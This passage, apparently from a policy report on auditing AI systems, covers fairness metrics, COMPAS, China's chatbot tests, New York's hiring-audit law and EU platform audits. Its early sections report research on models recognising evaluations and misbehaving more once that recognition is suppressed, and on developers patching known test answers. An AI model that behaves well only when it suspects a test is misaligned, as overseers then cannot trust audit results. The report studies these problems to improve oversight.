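The system may also change after the audit. A developer can keep the same model but give it new tools, loosen a filter or rewrite its standing instructions, and any of these can alter what it does. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state which version and settings each finding covers, and they want the finding to lapse when something important changes. But the industry has not agreed on which changes count as important. A regulator could reasonably start by repeating its cheapest tests after every update and saving the expensive ones for major releases.

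Casper and colleagues also point out that a developer who knows the test cases can correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw alone. The regulator should therefore publish its standard but keep its test cases secret. For instance, it could announce that it will count wrongly stopped payments without revealing which old files it will use. Keeping the cases secret is harder with a frontier model that runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer may be able to read the questions as they arrive. Brundage and colleagues propose secure test environments that the company can neither observe nor influence.

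A model may even recognise a test without its developer's help. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use, and asked them which were which. On the same scale as before, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. The experiment did not measure how often models recognise tests unprompted, or whether they behave differently when they do.

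Some models mention unprompted that they may be in a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an Anthropic evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 9 per cent of transcripts. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its own tests. Counting these remarks gives only a lower limit on how often models recognise a test, because a model can recognise one without mentioning it.

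There is also some evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to make it less likely to voice suspicion of a test, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more when researchers tempted it. In those cases, an audit of the unaltered model would have been too favourable. Li and colleagues note that an audit can also be too harsh, since a model that believes it is in a simulation may misbehave because it expects no real consequences.

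*The Evaluation Differential* recommends that auditors conclude only what their evidence supports. If a model behaved well only in tests that it could probably recognise, the auditor should report exactly that and make no claim about its behaviour in ordinary use. This is sensible, but behaviour in ordinary use is what the regulator most wants to know about.

### Methods that lag behind the models

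Even an honest developer may ask auditors to measure something nobody yet knows how to measure. Krywko reports that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier model. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit lab, found that models behave slightly differently depending on who appears to be using them, and tend to give AI company employees more cautious answers. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the lab, told Krywko that the field does not really know how to solve this. Krywko also mentions a wider problem, which is that the reasoning that AI models write out before answering is becoming less reliable evidence.

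Chiodo proposes observing models without giving them cues that they are being observed. Steinhardt objects that a random sample of real conversations will not reveal new problems before they happen. Regulators probably need evidence from both tests and real conversations, because tests may be unrepresentative and a dangerous failure found in real conversations has already reached the public.

The lag is mostly a problem for frontier models. Statisticians have long known how to measure the errors of a fraud score, and the score works the same way on a test case as on a real claimant. If the benefits agency has no reliable error rate, the more likely reason is that nobody asked for one.

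### What partial evidence is worth

Showing that an AI system has a fault takes much less evidence than ruling one out, because a single reproducible failure is enough. This is how one METR employee could learn something important about Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks.

Small tests can also expose false claims. Suppose the vendor tells the agency that its score wrongly flags only 1 per cent of honest claimants, when the true rate is 2.4 per cent. An auditor who tests the score on 1,000 honest claimants will find about 24 wrongly flagged, rather than the 10 or so expected from the vendor's figure. If that figure were true, a result that bad would occur in about one audit in 10,000.

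The value of a clean audit result depends on how much the system is used and how serious its failures are. If the tests were representative, a failure rate below one in a thousand could still mean up to a million failures in a billion uses. For software that handles 10,000 cases a year, it means no more than about ten failures a year. An agency might accept that rate for clerical errors it can quickly reverse, but reject it for mistakes that leave a family without money for food.

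Like disclosure, audits may also improve conduct that nobody ends up checking. Casper and colleagues think audits can deter developers from taking risks. Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*, offers a little evidence for this from interviews about New York City's law on hiring software. Groves considers the law a failure overall, but some auditors said it had led companies to adopt broader responsible-AI practices. Although auditors have a commercial reason to say this, the effect is plausible, especially where companies cannot predict which records an auditor will ask for.

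People may take a clean report as evidence of more than the auditor found. In Brundage and colleagues' model conclusion for an AAL-1 audit, the auditors report that the evaluation lasted three weeks, that they had only query access, and that they found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A company that advertises this result as "independently audited for safety" is making a claim that its auditor did not make.

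## Can public values be turned into criteria an auditor can apply?

In the 1980s, American Airlines let other airlines use its flight-booking software. An audit found that the software put American's own flights at the top of every search, even when they were longer or more expensive. The company's president told Congress that this advantage was the reason for building the system. Regulation eventually dealt with the bias, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The auditors and the airline agreed about what the software did but disagreed about whether it was acceptable, and more testing would not have settled that disagreement.

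Laws and company policies call for auditors to check that AI systems are fair, safe or respectful of privacy. Before an audit starts, somebody has to decide what fairness requires of the system being audited and which numbers would show that it falls short.

### Shared values and public reasons

Barry Bozeman, an American scholar of public administration, uses "public values" for the rights, duties and principles on which a society broadly agrees. In *Public values* (2019), he drew on data from more than 2,000 US citizens and found widespread agreement about only a handful of values. When respondents had to apply values to short invented cases, their answers were inconsistent. An auditor who relied on a survey of abstract values would therefore know little about what the public wants done in a given case.

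Scholars also mean different things by "public values." *Without Blinders* (de Graaf and van der Wal, 2017), a review of 50 publications, found that political scientists tend to connect public values with the actual public, while legal scholars often treat them as interests or rights. The difference matters when most people care little about a right that protects a minority.

In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2017), Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, looks for a standard in political philosophy rather than opinion surveys. Binns imagines a bank whose software refuses someone a loan. The bank might defend the refusal by citing the past success of its methods, the science behind its psychometric test or even divine providence, and the applicant might reject all of these. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's standards prevail, but if the applicant's do,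 one person with unusual views can object to a perfectly good system.

Binns's answer is "public reason", the idea that rules must rest on grounds that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion or moral outlook. Suppose a letting agency trains a tenant-scoring system on the decisions of landlords who turned people away because of their religion. The agency could not defend the resulting scores on such grounds, so it would have to remove the bias. A tenant who had benefited from the bias could not justify an objection to its removal on such grounds either.

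Binns considers two objections to the test. The first is that it is redundant, since democratic laws have already been through public debate. Binns replies that legislators cannot foresee everything a system may do, and that a company forced to state its goals and limits will sometimes discover that it is breaking the law. The second is that nobody can justify the output of a model nobody understands. Binns thinks that many models are less opaque than people fear, and that if a company can say only that a neural network produced the answer, we may decide that its justification fails by default.

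Two other objections seem harder to answer. A whole society can agree on a prejudice, in which case its shared reasons will be prejudiced too. Public reason may also permit several incompatible principles. Any reasonable person could accept that the same score should mean the same thing for everyone, and that innocent people in every group should run the same risk of a false accusation. Public reason rules out appeals to divine providence, but it does not choose between these two principles, and a fraud score usually cannot satisfy both.

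### From a value to a measurement

The Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG) describes a path that starts when someone identifies a value, runs through policy and service design, and ends in the benefit or harm people experience. An auditor needs the middle of that path in more detail. The table provides this for the benefits agency, assuming that half of its 10,000 claimants are younger and half are older.

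| Step | In the benefits case | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Fairness to claimants | Which values the audit covers and which it leaves out |
| Norm | Mistakes must not fall more heavily on honest people in one age group | What fairness requires here, and whom it protects |
| Criterion | The two groups' rates of wrongly stopped payments may differ by at most five percentage points | Which errors to compare, how to compare them and how large a gap to allow |
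| Measurement | Run the score on closed files and count the mistakes | Which files to use, and who counts as honest |

The choice of which value to audit can exclude the most important problem. Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, knows of none that has let independent auditors test whether its product predicts who will do the job well. One tool that rates applicants from video gave much higher scores to the same video after a bookshelf or a pair of glasses was digitally added. If a bookshelf raised men's and women's scores equally, the tool could pass a bias audit and still be useless. Auditing only for bias can also miss privacy violations. Hayes and colleagues recall that the American retailer Target correctly inferred a teenager's pregnancy from her shopping and sent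 baby coupons to her home, where her father learned of it. Treating all pregnant customers equally would not have prevented this.

A **norm** turns the value into something a person must or must not do. According to *Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), a law review article, legal rules on discrimination generally work as side constraints, which rule out certain conduct but otherwise leave the company free to pursue its aims. Computer scientists, by contrast, often treat fairness as a quantity for software to maximise. An auditor can more easily check whether a company has breached a constraint than whether its software is as fair as possible.

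The criterion in the table is less strict than it looks. It would pass a score that errs against younger people four times as often as older ones, as the next part of this section shows.

Measurement depends on records made for another purpose. The agency knows that a claimant cheated only if an investigator looked. If investigators have always looked harder at younger people, the files will show more cheats among them, and a score that agrees with the files will appear accurate. Cleaning up the data can hide this problem. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes an experiment that evened out the groups' success rates in hiring data. The usual measures then showed parity, but data from audit studies, which usually compare how employers treat matched applicants, still showed a gap of about 10 per cent.

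If nobody with authority makes these decisions, the staff make them. For *Improvising Accountability*, Gagua (2025) spent a year and a half observing a Dutch regulator that was building AI systems to help choose whom to inspect. One manager's team and the legal department each thought the other was documenting the risks. Data scientists built a tool to explain the system's results and then realised that most users did not understand it. "Sometimes we just had to go with what felt right," said one participant. Gagua sees this improvisation as resilience, and it may have been, but a claimant would have trouble finding out who had decided what. The findings are preliminary and come from one agency.

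### Two groups and one score

At its threshold of 80, the fraud score catches 60 of the agency's 100 cheats and stops payments to 240 honest people. Suppose that 80 of the cheats are among the 5,000 younger claimants and 20 are among the 5,000 older ones, so the groups' base rates of fraud are 1.6 per cent and 0.4 per cent.

People who want the score to be fair might ask for three measures to be the same in both groups: the **predictive value** (the share of flagged people who are cheats), the **false positive rate** (the share of honest people who are flagged), and the **false negative rate** (the share of cheats who are missed). Each of the three versions of the score in the table meets two of these demands and fails the other.

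| Version | Claimants | Cheats caught | Honest people flagged | Predictive value | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Younger | 48 of 80 | 192 | 20% | **3.9%** | 40% |
| A | Older | 12 of 20 | 48 | 20% | **1.0%** | 40% |
| B | Younger | 48 of 80 | 119 | **29%** | 2.4% | 40% |
| B | Older | 12 of 20 | 121 | **9%** | 2.4% | 40% |
| C | Younger | 15 of 80 | 60 | 20% | 1.2% | **81%** |
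| C | Older | 15 of 20 | 60 | 20% | 1.2% | **25%** |

Version A shows why the demands conflict. With a predictive value of 20 per cent, the score flags four honest people for every cheat it catches. It catches 48 younger cheats and 12 older ones, so it also flags 192 honest younger people and 48 honest older people. The two groups contain almost the same number of honest people, so an honest younger claimant is about four times as likely to lose her payments. This can happen even if the score does not use age.

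Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expresses the relationship as a formula, where *p* is the base rate, PPV the predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, everything on the right side of the equation is equal except the base rate, *p*. For a simple yes-or-no flag, different base rates must then produce different false positive rates, unless the score never flags an honest person or catches no cheats.

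Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They required that a score of 30 per cent mean a 30 per cent chance of cheating in both groups, that cheats have the same average score in both groups, and that honest people also have the same average score in both groups. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it would still apply if caseworkers replaced the software.

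Different people have good reasons to prefer different versions. Honest older claimants do best under A, which flags 48 of them, while honest younger ones would prefer B or C. A caseworker could object to B because a flagged younger person is three times as likely to be a cheat as a flagged older one, so the caseworker would soon learn to treat flags differently by age. C misses most younger cheats. The vendor might not have the data to build all three versions, but even with unlimited data it could not build one that met all three demands, unless one of the exceptions applied.

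### ProPublica against the maker of COMPAS

This conflict became famous because two sides tested the same product, COMPAS, and each found what it was looking for. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. It counted anyone COMPAS rated medium or high risk as "higher risk".

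| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Predictive value: higher-risk defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate: rated higher risk but did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: rated low risk but reoffended | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica and Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, both read the tool's figures correctly. ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied, citing the predictive values, that a higher-risk rating meant about the same for both races.

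Chouldechova showed that a gap in error rates is unavoidable when a tool has the same predictive value for two groups that reoffend at different rates. Suppose COMPAS had met Northpointe's standard exactly, with a predictive value of 63 per cent for both groups, and had also missed 28 per cent of reoffenders in each. With the reoffending rates ProPublica reported, Chouldechova's formula gives a false positive rate of 45 per cent for black defendants and about 27 per cent for white ones, so most of the gap would have remained.

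*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had also made a mistake in assembling its data, which inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting it lowers the base rates and changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

Neither ProPublica nor Northpointe could measure crime itself. ProPublica counted new offences that led to a jail booking, following Northpointe's definition as closely as it could. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and a score that predicts arrests perfectly will reproduce that difference. An auditor could check either side's fairness measure against these records without noticing the effect of policing.

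Agreeing on a measure would not have answered every complaint either. Narayanan asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial gap. Courts that detain people before trial because of a risk score are locking them up for things they have not done. Some people think this is wrong whatever the defendant's race, and comparing error rates cannot settle whether they are right.

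### What the auditor can still contribute

The conflict is less strict in practice than the proofs suggest. Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, found that many models can meet several fairness criteria at once if small differences between groups are accepted. Kleinberg and colleagues had shown that this stops being possible as the allowed differences shrink, unless the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. A regulator may therefore avoid the conflict by permitting a small gap between groups, but it has to specify how large that gap can be.

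The result of an audit can also depend on whether the auditor compares two groups by the difference between their rates or by the ratio. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that a regulator who looks at the difference may miss possible discrimination that the ratio would reveal, and the reverse. Under version A, 240 mistakes produce false positive rates of 3.9 per cent for younger people and 1.0 per cent for older people. The difference is about three points, which passes the five-point criterion proposed earlier, but the ratio is about four to one. An auditor could also describe the same mistakes by comparing the shares of honest people who keep their payments, 96 per cent of the younger and 99 per cent of the older. The lower share is 97 per cent of the higher, which would comfortably satisfy the four-fifths ratio that American regulators use as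 a rule of thumb in hiring.

Better prediction does reduce the conflict. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, studied risk scores that are correct on average across the whole population. They showed that the three kinds of unfairness in the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, suitably weighted, add up to a fixed total:

total unfairness = mean squared error × (group's share of cheats − group's share of honest people)

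Younger people make up 80 per cent of the cheats and about 50 per cent of the honest claimants, so the term in brackets is about 0.3. If the vendor halves the score's mean squared error, the total halves too. If the vendor adjusts the score to look fairer on one measure without making it more accurate, the unfairness moves to another measure. Unfairness against younger people can cancel out unfairness against older people in the total, so a low total does not prove that the score is fair to everyone. Still, an auditor who finds that a vendor has neglected accuracy can criticise the vendor for that without choosing between measures of fairness.

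An auditor should also avoid certifying a system as "fair" without qualification. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that a system can pass any finite checklist of fairness criteria and still fail another criterion, as long as the data for the two groups differ. Adding well-chosen criteria shrinks the largest possible remaining gap but does not eliminate it. The theorem is less damning than it sounds, because it counts any difference in averages as a failure, including differences that nobody would think unjust. Still, it means that a certificate should name the criteria the auditor used.

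The auditor can also quantify the trade-off in the agency's choice of threshold. Lowering it from 90 to 80 catches 20 more cheats and stops payments to 180 more honest people, or nine for each extra cheat. Whether that is worth it depends on how bad it is to miss a cheat. In criminal justice, Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. Given the same correct audit figures, the agency would choose 90 if it weighed its own mistakes at the low end of that range, and 80 if it weighed them at the high end.

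### Who should choose?

Wong argues in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* that choosing between measures of fairness is a political question, because each measure favours some people's interests over others'. Judges and parole officers care about a risk score's predictive value, since they have to act on it, while defendants care about the chance that the score will wrongly label them dangerous. If nobody else chooses the measure, the company will, as large online platforms do when they set the benchmarks for their own audits.

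A **legislature** has the best claim to choose, because voters can remove its members. It could put a figure in the law, such as 60 wrongly stopped payments for every 10,000 claimants, and say which groups the auditor must compare. But Wong points out that laws change slowly, and that software can disadvantage groups that no discrimination law mentions, such as people with a certain pattern of online behaviour. Legislators may also prefer to vote for "fairness", because nobody objects to it, and leave the figure to someone else.

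The European Union has left much of the detail to private standards bodies. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and requires developers to look for biases in their data that could lead to discrimination. It sets no minimum accuracy and no limit on the gap between groups. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, to write technical standards for these requirements. Once the Commission has approved a standard and published a reference to it, a developer that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The committees missed their original deadline in 2025, and the delay was one of the main reasons the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

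Critics have complained since the Commission first proposed the Act that this hands choices about fundamental rights to unelected committees. A large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for years, which most civil rights groups cannot afford. Defenders can reply that the standards are voluntary, that the Commission has to assess them first, and that governments and the European Parliament can object. Those protections are useful against a bad standard but work less well against one with little content. Suppose a standard told vendors to select a fairness measure "suited to the context" and record their reasons. Few specialists would object to this, the vendor would select whichever version of its score was cheapest, and an auditor would confirm that the reasons were on file.

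An expert commission can at least include people with different interests. The commission that California dropped from SB 813 would have included representatives of civil society, workers and AI companies. But it would also have had to write criteria for whether a system's risk was "appropriate" given its purpose, the people affected and the severity of the possible harm. Experts can estimate the severity, but they aren't trained to decide what risk is appropriate.

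**Asking the public** directly has worked reasonably well on a small scale. In 2019, two citizens' juries in Coventry and Manchester considered whether AI systems should prioritise accuracy or explanations of their decisions. Most jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but they gave more weight to explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. Bozeman's survey suggests that people apply abstract values inconsistently, which is a reason to give them concrete choices like these. A jury could have a sensible argument about versions A, B and C of the fraud score in an afternoon if it were shown how many people each would harm.

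Developers of frontier models have tried something similar. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own, and the company trained an experimental model on the public's version. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in various countries to judge its models' answers, compared their views with its written rules, and adopted some of the changes they implied while rejecting or postponing others. Both exercises gave the companies new information. But each company chose the participants and the questions and could ignore the answers, so the public advised the companies but could not hold them to account.

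Participants also depend on whoever explains the options to them. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that even well-meant efforts to explain algorithms can leave citizens dependent on AI experts and officials. Pamuk wants explanations that help the public scrutinise the people in power. A citizens' jury would need its own advisers and the right to ask why the agency scores claimants at all.

Wong would judge any of these arrangements by a framework from health care, where officials must often decide which treatments to fund. The framework requires decision-makers to publish their reasons, rely on reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant, let people challenge the decision, and make sure that somebody enforces these conditions. A parliament that set the limit on wrongly stopped payments after hearing from a citizens' jury, and left the sampling method to a standards body,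 could meet all four conditions. So could a regulator that set a temporary limit because parliament had not acted, provided parliament could overrule it.

### China's test for "core socialist values"

China has gone further than any other country in testing AI models against state-defined values. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". The Measures prohibit, among other things, content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, but also require providers to prevent discrimination. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Services that businesses use only internally are exempt.

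A 2024 technical document turned these values into numerical tests. It lists 31 risks under five headings, which include violations of core socialist values, discrimination, and infringements of other people's rights. The provider, or an outside assessor it hires, must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and put at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model is also tested on a separate set of questions it should not answer, and must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it is asked.

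The regulators evidently foresaw that companies would make their models refuse anything remotely political. So the document also requires test questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and allows it to refuse no more than 5 per cent of them. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 keeps this approach. Officials run their own tests before registering a service, and had registered more than 300 services by the end of 2024.

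The Chinese rules show that a government can turn even a slogan into a pass mark if it is willing to decide what counts as a good answer, although many Western companies and regulators say that values are too vague to test. The rules also address a trade-off between two kinds of error, which most American audit laws do not.

But the government also wrote the list of values, and many of the questions concern the government itself. A chatbot that gave an accurate account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would fail the test. Even a careful assessor who was independent of the company would have to fail it, because the assessor has no authority to say that the answer was true and the criterion wrong. A provider that disagrees cannot expect a court, an opposition party or a newspaper to take up its case. The items on discrimination may well protect people, but the public has no way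 to insist on them if the authorities lose interest.

Elected governments also write criteria that suit them. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's definition of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and the order gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. An auditor who applied that definition faithfully would check models against one side of an American political argument. But the order covers only what the government buys, and opponents can criticise the definition in public, challenge it in court and campaign to replace the president.

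## What happened when independent audits became compulsory?

Two compulsory audit regimes have run long enough for outsiders to judge them. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring yearly bias audits of software that employers use in hiring and promotion. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, which published their first audit reports in late 2024. New York gave auditors an exact formula, while the EU gave them broad legal duties to interpret. Both let the audited companies make important decisions about the audit.

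### New York City's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) prohibits employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website before using the tool. At least ten business days in advance, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that the tool will be used and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer can usually refuse.

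The auditor must not have helped build, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or the vendor still chooses and pays the auditor, so these are commissioned audits. A first violation costs at most $500, and each later one costs between $500 and $1,500. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

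The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, narrowed that phrase in its rules. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The benefits agency could easily escape a law with this wording by describing the fraud score as one of several things that caseworkers consider, even if in practice they always follow it.

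### How to calculate an impact ratio

The audit must report an **impact ratio** for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, this is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The table shows some rows from an example in the city's rules.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
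|---|---|---|---|---|
| *By race or ethnicity* | | | | |
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50.0% | 0.97 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| *By race and sex together* | | | | |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

The ratio for black applicants is 43.6 divided by 51.7, or 0.84. A ratio below 0.8 fails the four-fifths rule and suggests possible discrimination. Native American women are the only group below 0.8 in the city's full example.

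However, the rules let an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, and these 17 women make up less than 1 per cent. The exemption makes statistical sense, because in a group this small, selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.90. But it means that the smallest groups may never appear in an audit, even if the tool treats them badly.

Some tools give candidates a score instead of selecting them. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may have little to do with who gets the job. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, giving a perfect impact ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 100 candidates, and 80 of them are men, then 8 per cent of men and 2 per cent of women get an interview. The impact ratio for interviews is 0.25, but the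 auditor does not have to report it.

Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio between the selection rates of different groups. It allows an employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men to publish that result and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, so the published audit could become evidence against the employer in court.

### Why silence does not prove a violation

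About five months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators, acting as job seekers, looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13 (Wright and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024).

About 95 per cent of these employers had no audit on their websites, but the researchers could not tell how many of them were breaking the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such software at all. It might use the software but have decided that the law did not cover it, or still be looking for an auditor. It might also have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties, because one gave the score more weight than the other. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that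 comply but not the ones that don't.

An employer takes a legal risk by publishing an audit and may face no consequences if it doesn't. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for not publishing at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day) and point out that a discrimination case could cost much more. When their paper came out, they knew of no complaints to the department.

This makes the published results hard to interpret. The audits the students found contained 386 impact ratios, and 96 per cent were above 0.8. That could mean that hiring software in New York is mostly fair by this measure, or that employers with bad ratios decided the law did not apply to them.

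### What the published audits leave out

*Auditing the Audits* (2025) covers 116 audits from 44 reports, all that Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues could find by early November 2024. These included audits for about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, though not all such software falls under the law.

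A team of six spent hundreds of hours finding the audits because the city keeps no central collection. A job seeker deciding whether to apply somewhere is unlikely to search this hard. Some employers posted new audits at the same web address as the old ones, which erased the earlier results. One report disappeared from its website before the team had saved it properly.

Many audits also left out applicants whose race or sex was unknown. The city's example excludes 250 such applicants. Suppose 100 of them were black and the tool selected 20 of those 100. If nothing else changed, the selection rate for black applicants would fall to 190 out of 490, or 38.8 per cent, and their impact ratio would drop from 0.84 to 0.75. After allowing for such missing data, Gerchick and colleagues found that many real tools could breach the four-fifths rule.

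Pooling data can also hide problems. Several employers may share one audit of the same tool, based on their combined records, so an employer can publish a good ratio that is weak evidence of how the tool treats its own applicants. Pooling different jobs can hide bias too, because a tool that favours women for office work and men for warehouse work may look balanced overall. Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* that a Stanford study found hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

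The auditors Groves interviewed said they struggled to get the data they needed. This is partly because the law binds employers, while vendors usually hold the model and its training data. The auditors also worried that the law's vague wording would let dishonest companies choose whichever data made them look best. Groves concluded from public comments on the draft rules that industry lobbying had shaped the definition of which tools the law covers and helped to keep age, disability and pregnancy out of the audits.

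### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

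According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. Their firm sells help with such audits, so it benefits when employers worry about enforcement, but its account agrees with DLA Piper's. The department had a formal workbook for investigations and could consult the city's technology office, but it had made little use of either.

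We may learn more from how the department chose the companies than from the 17 problems. It took its 32 names from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits. It therefore checked only employers that had made some effort to comply, and left out those that had published no audit.

Otherwise, the department waited for complaints, which often failed to reach it. When the state's auditors called the city's 311 hotline to report problems with hiring tools, 75 per cent of their calls went to the wrong place. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Candidates who don't know that an employer uses such a tool are also unlikely to complain about it.

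The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised to route complaints properly, consult technical experts and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It refused to look for violators before receiving complaints, to study why so few people complain, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The state's auditors thought the department had this power but rarely used it.

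The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given it more money and staff, and it has a new research division for investigations that rely on data. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) names algorithmic decisions as one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine stressed enforcing the city's existing laws in a speech shortly before an October 2026 council hearing.

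More investigators would help with the 17 problems, and with employers that never commissioned an audit because they expected nobody to check. Extra investigators would help less with an employer whose recruiters give the software slightly less weight than the interview, because the law would cover that employer only if its definition changed.

### Europe's yearly audits

The DSA avoids this uncertainty about who is covered because the European Commission designates the platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of them to hire and pay an independent auditor every year. The audit extends well beyond bias to how a platform handles reports of illegal content, explains its recommendations, protects children, labels advertising, and assesses the risks it creates for elections, public health and fundamental rights.

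An auditor can give one of three opinions. **Positive** means that the platform complied, **positive with comments** means that it complied but should improve something, and **negative** means that it did not comply. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion may withhold an opinion, which accountants call a disclaimer. When an opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures, and the platform must carry them out or explain why it has not. The Commission receives the reports.

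The rules for auditors look demanding on paper. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) explain in *Doing Audits Right?* that auditors must describe their tests, justify their sample sizes and reach a "reasonable level of assurance". The choice of sample matters a great deal on a social network. An auditor can find posts that moderators missed by sampling what is still online, but to find posts they wrongly removed, the auditor also needs a sample from before moderation.

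### How a platform can pass most tests and fail

Compact's *From regulation to reality* counted negative reports for 18 of the 19 platforms in the first round of audits. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) shows much better figures for individual obligations. KPMG is one of the main auditors under the Act, so it is partly assessing its own profession.

| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
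|---|---|---|
| Platforms with published reports | 19 | 23 |
| Single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

The two sets of results are consistent because an auditor judges dozens of obligations, and a single negative finding is usually enough to make the overall opinion negative. Suppose an audit covers 60 obligations, each with an 11 per cent chance of a negative finding. If the findings were independent, the chance of no negative findings would be 0.89⁶⁰, or about one in a thousand. Even at 6 per cent, it would be about one in forty. In practice the findings are not independent, because a badly run platform tends to fail several tests, but nearly every platform would still fail overall.

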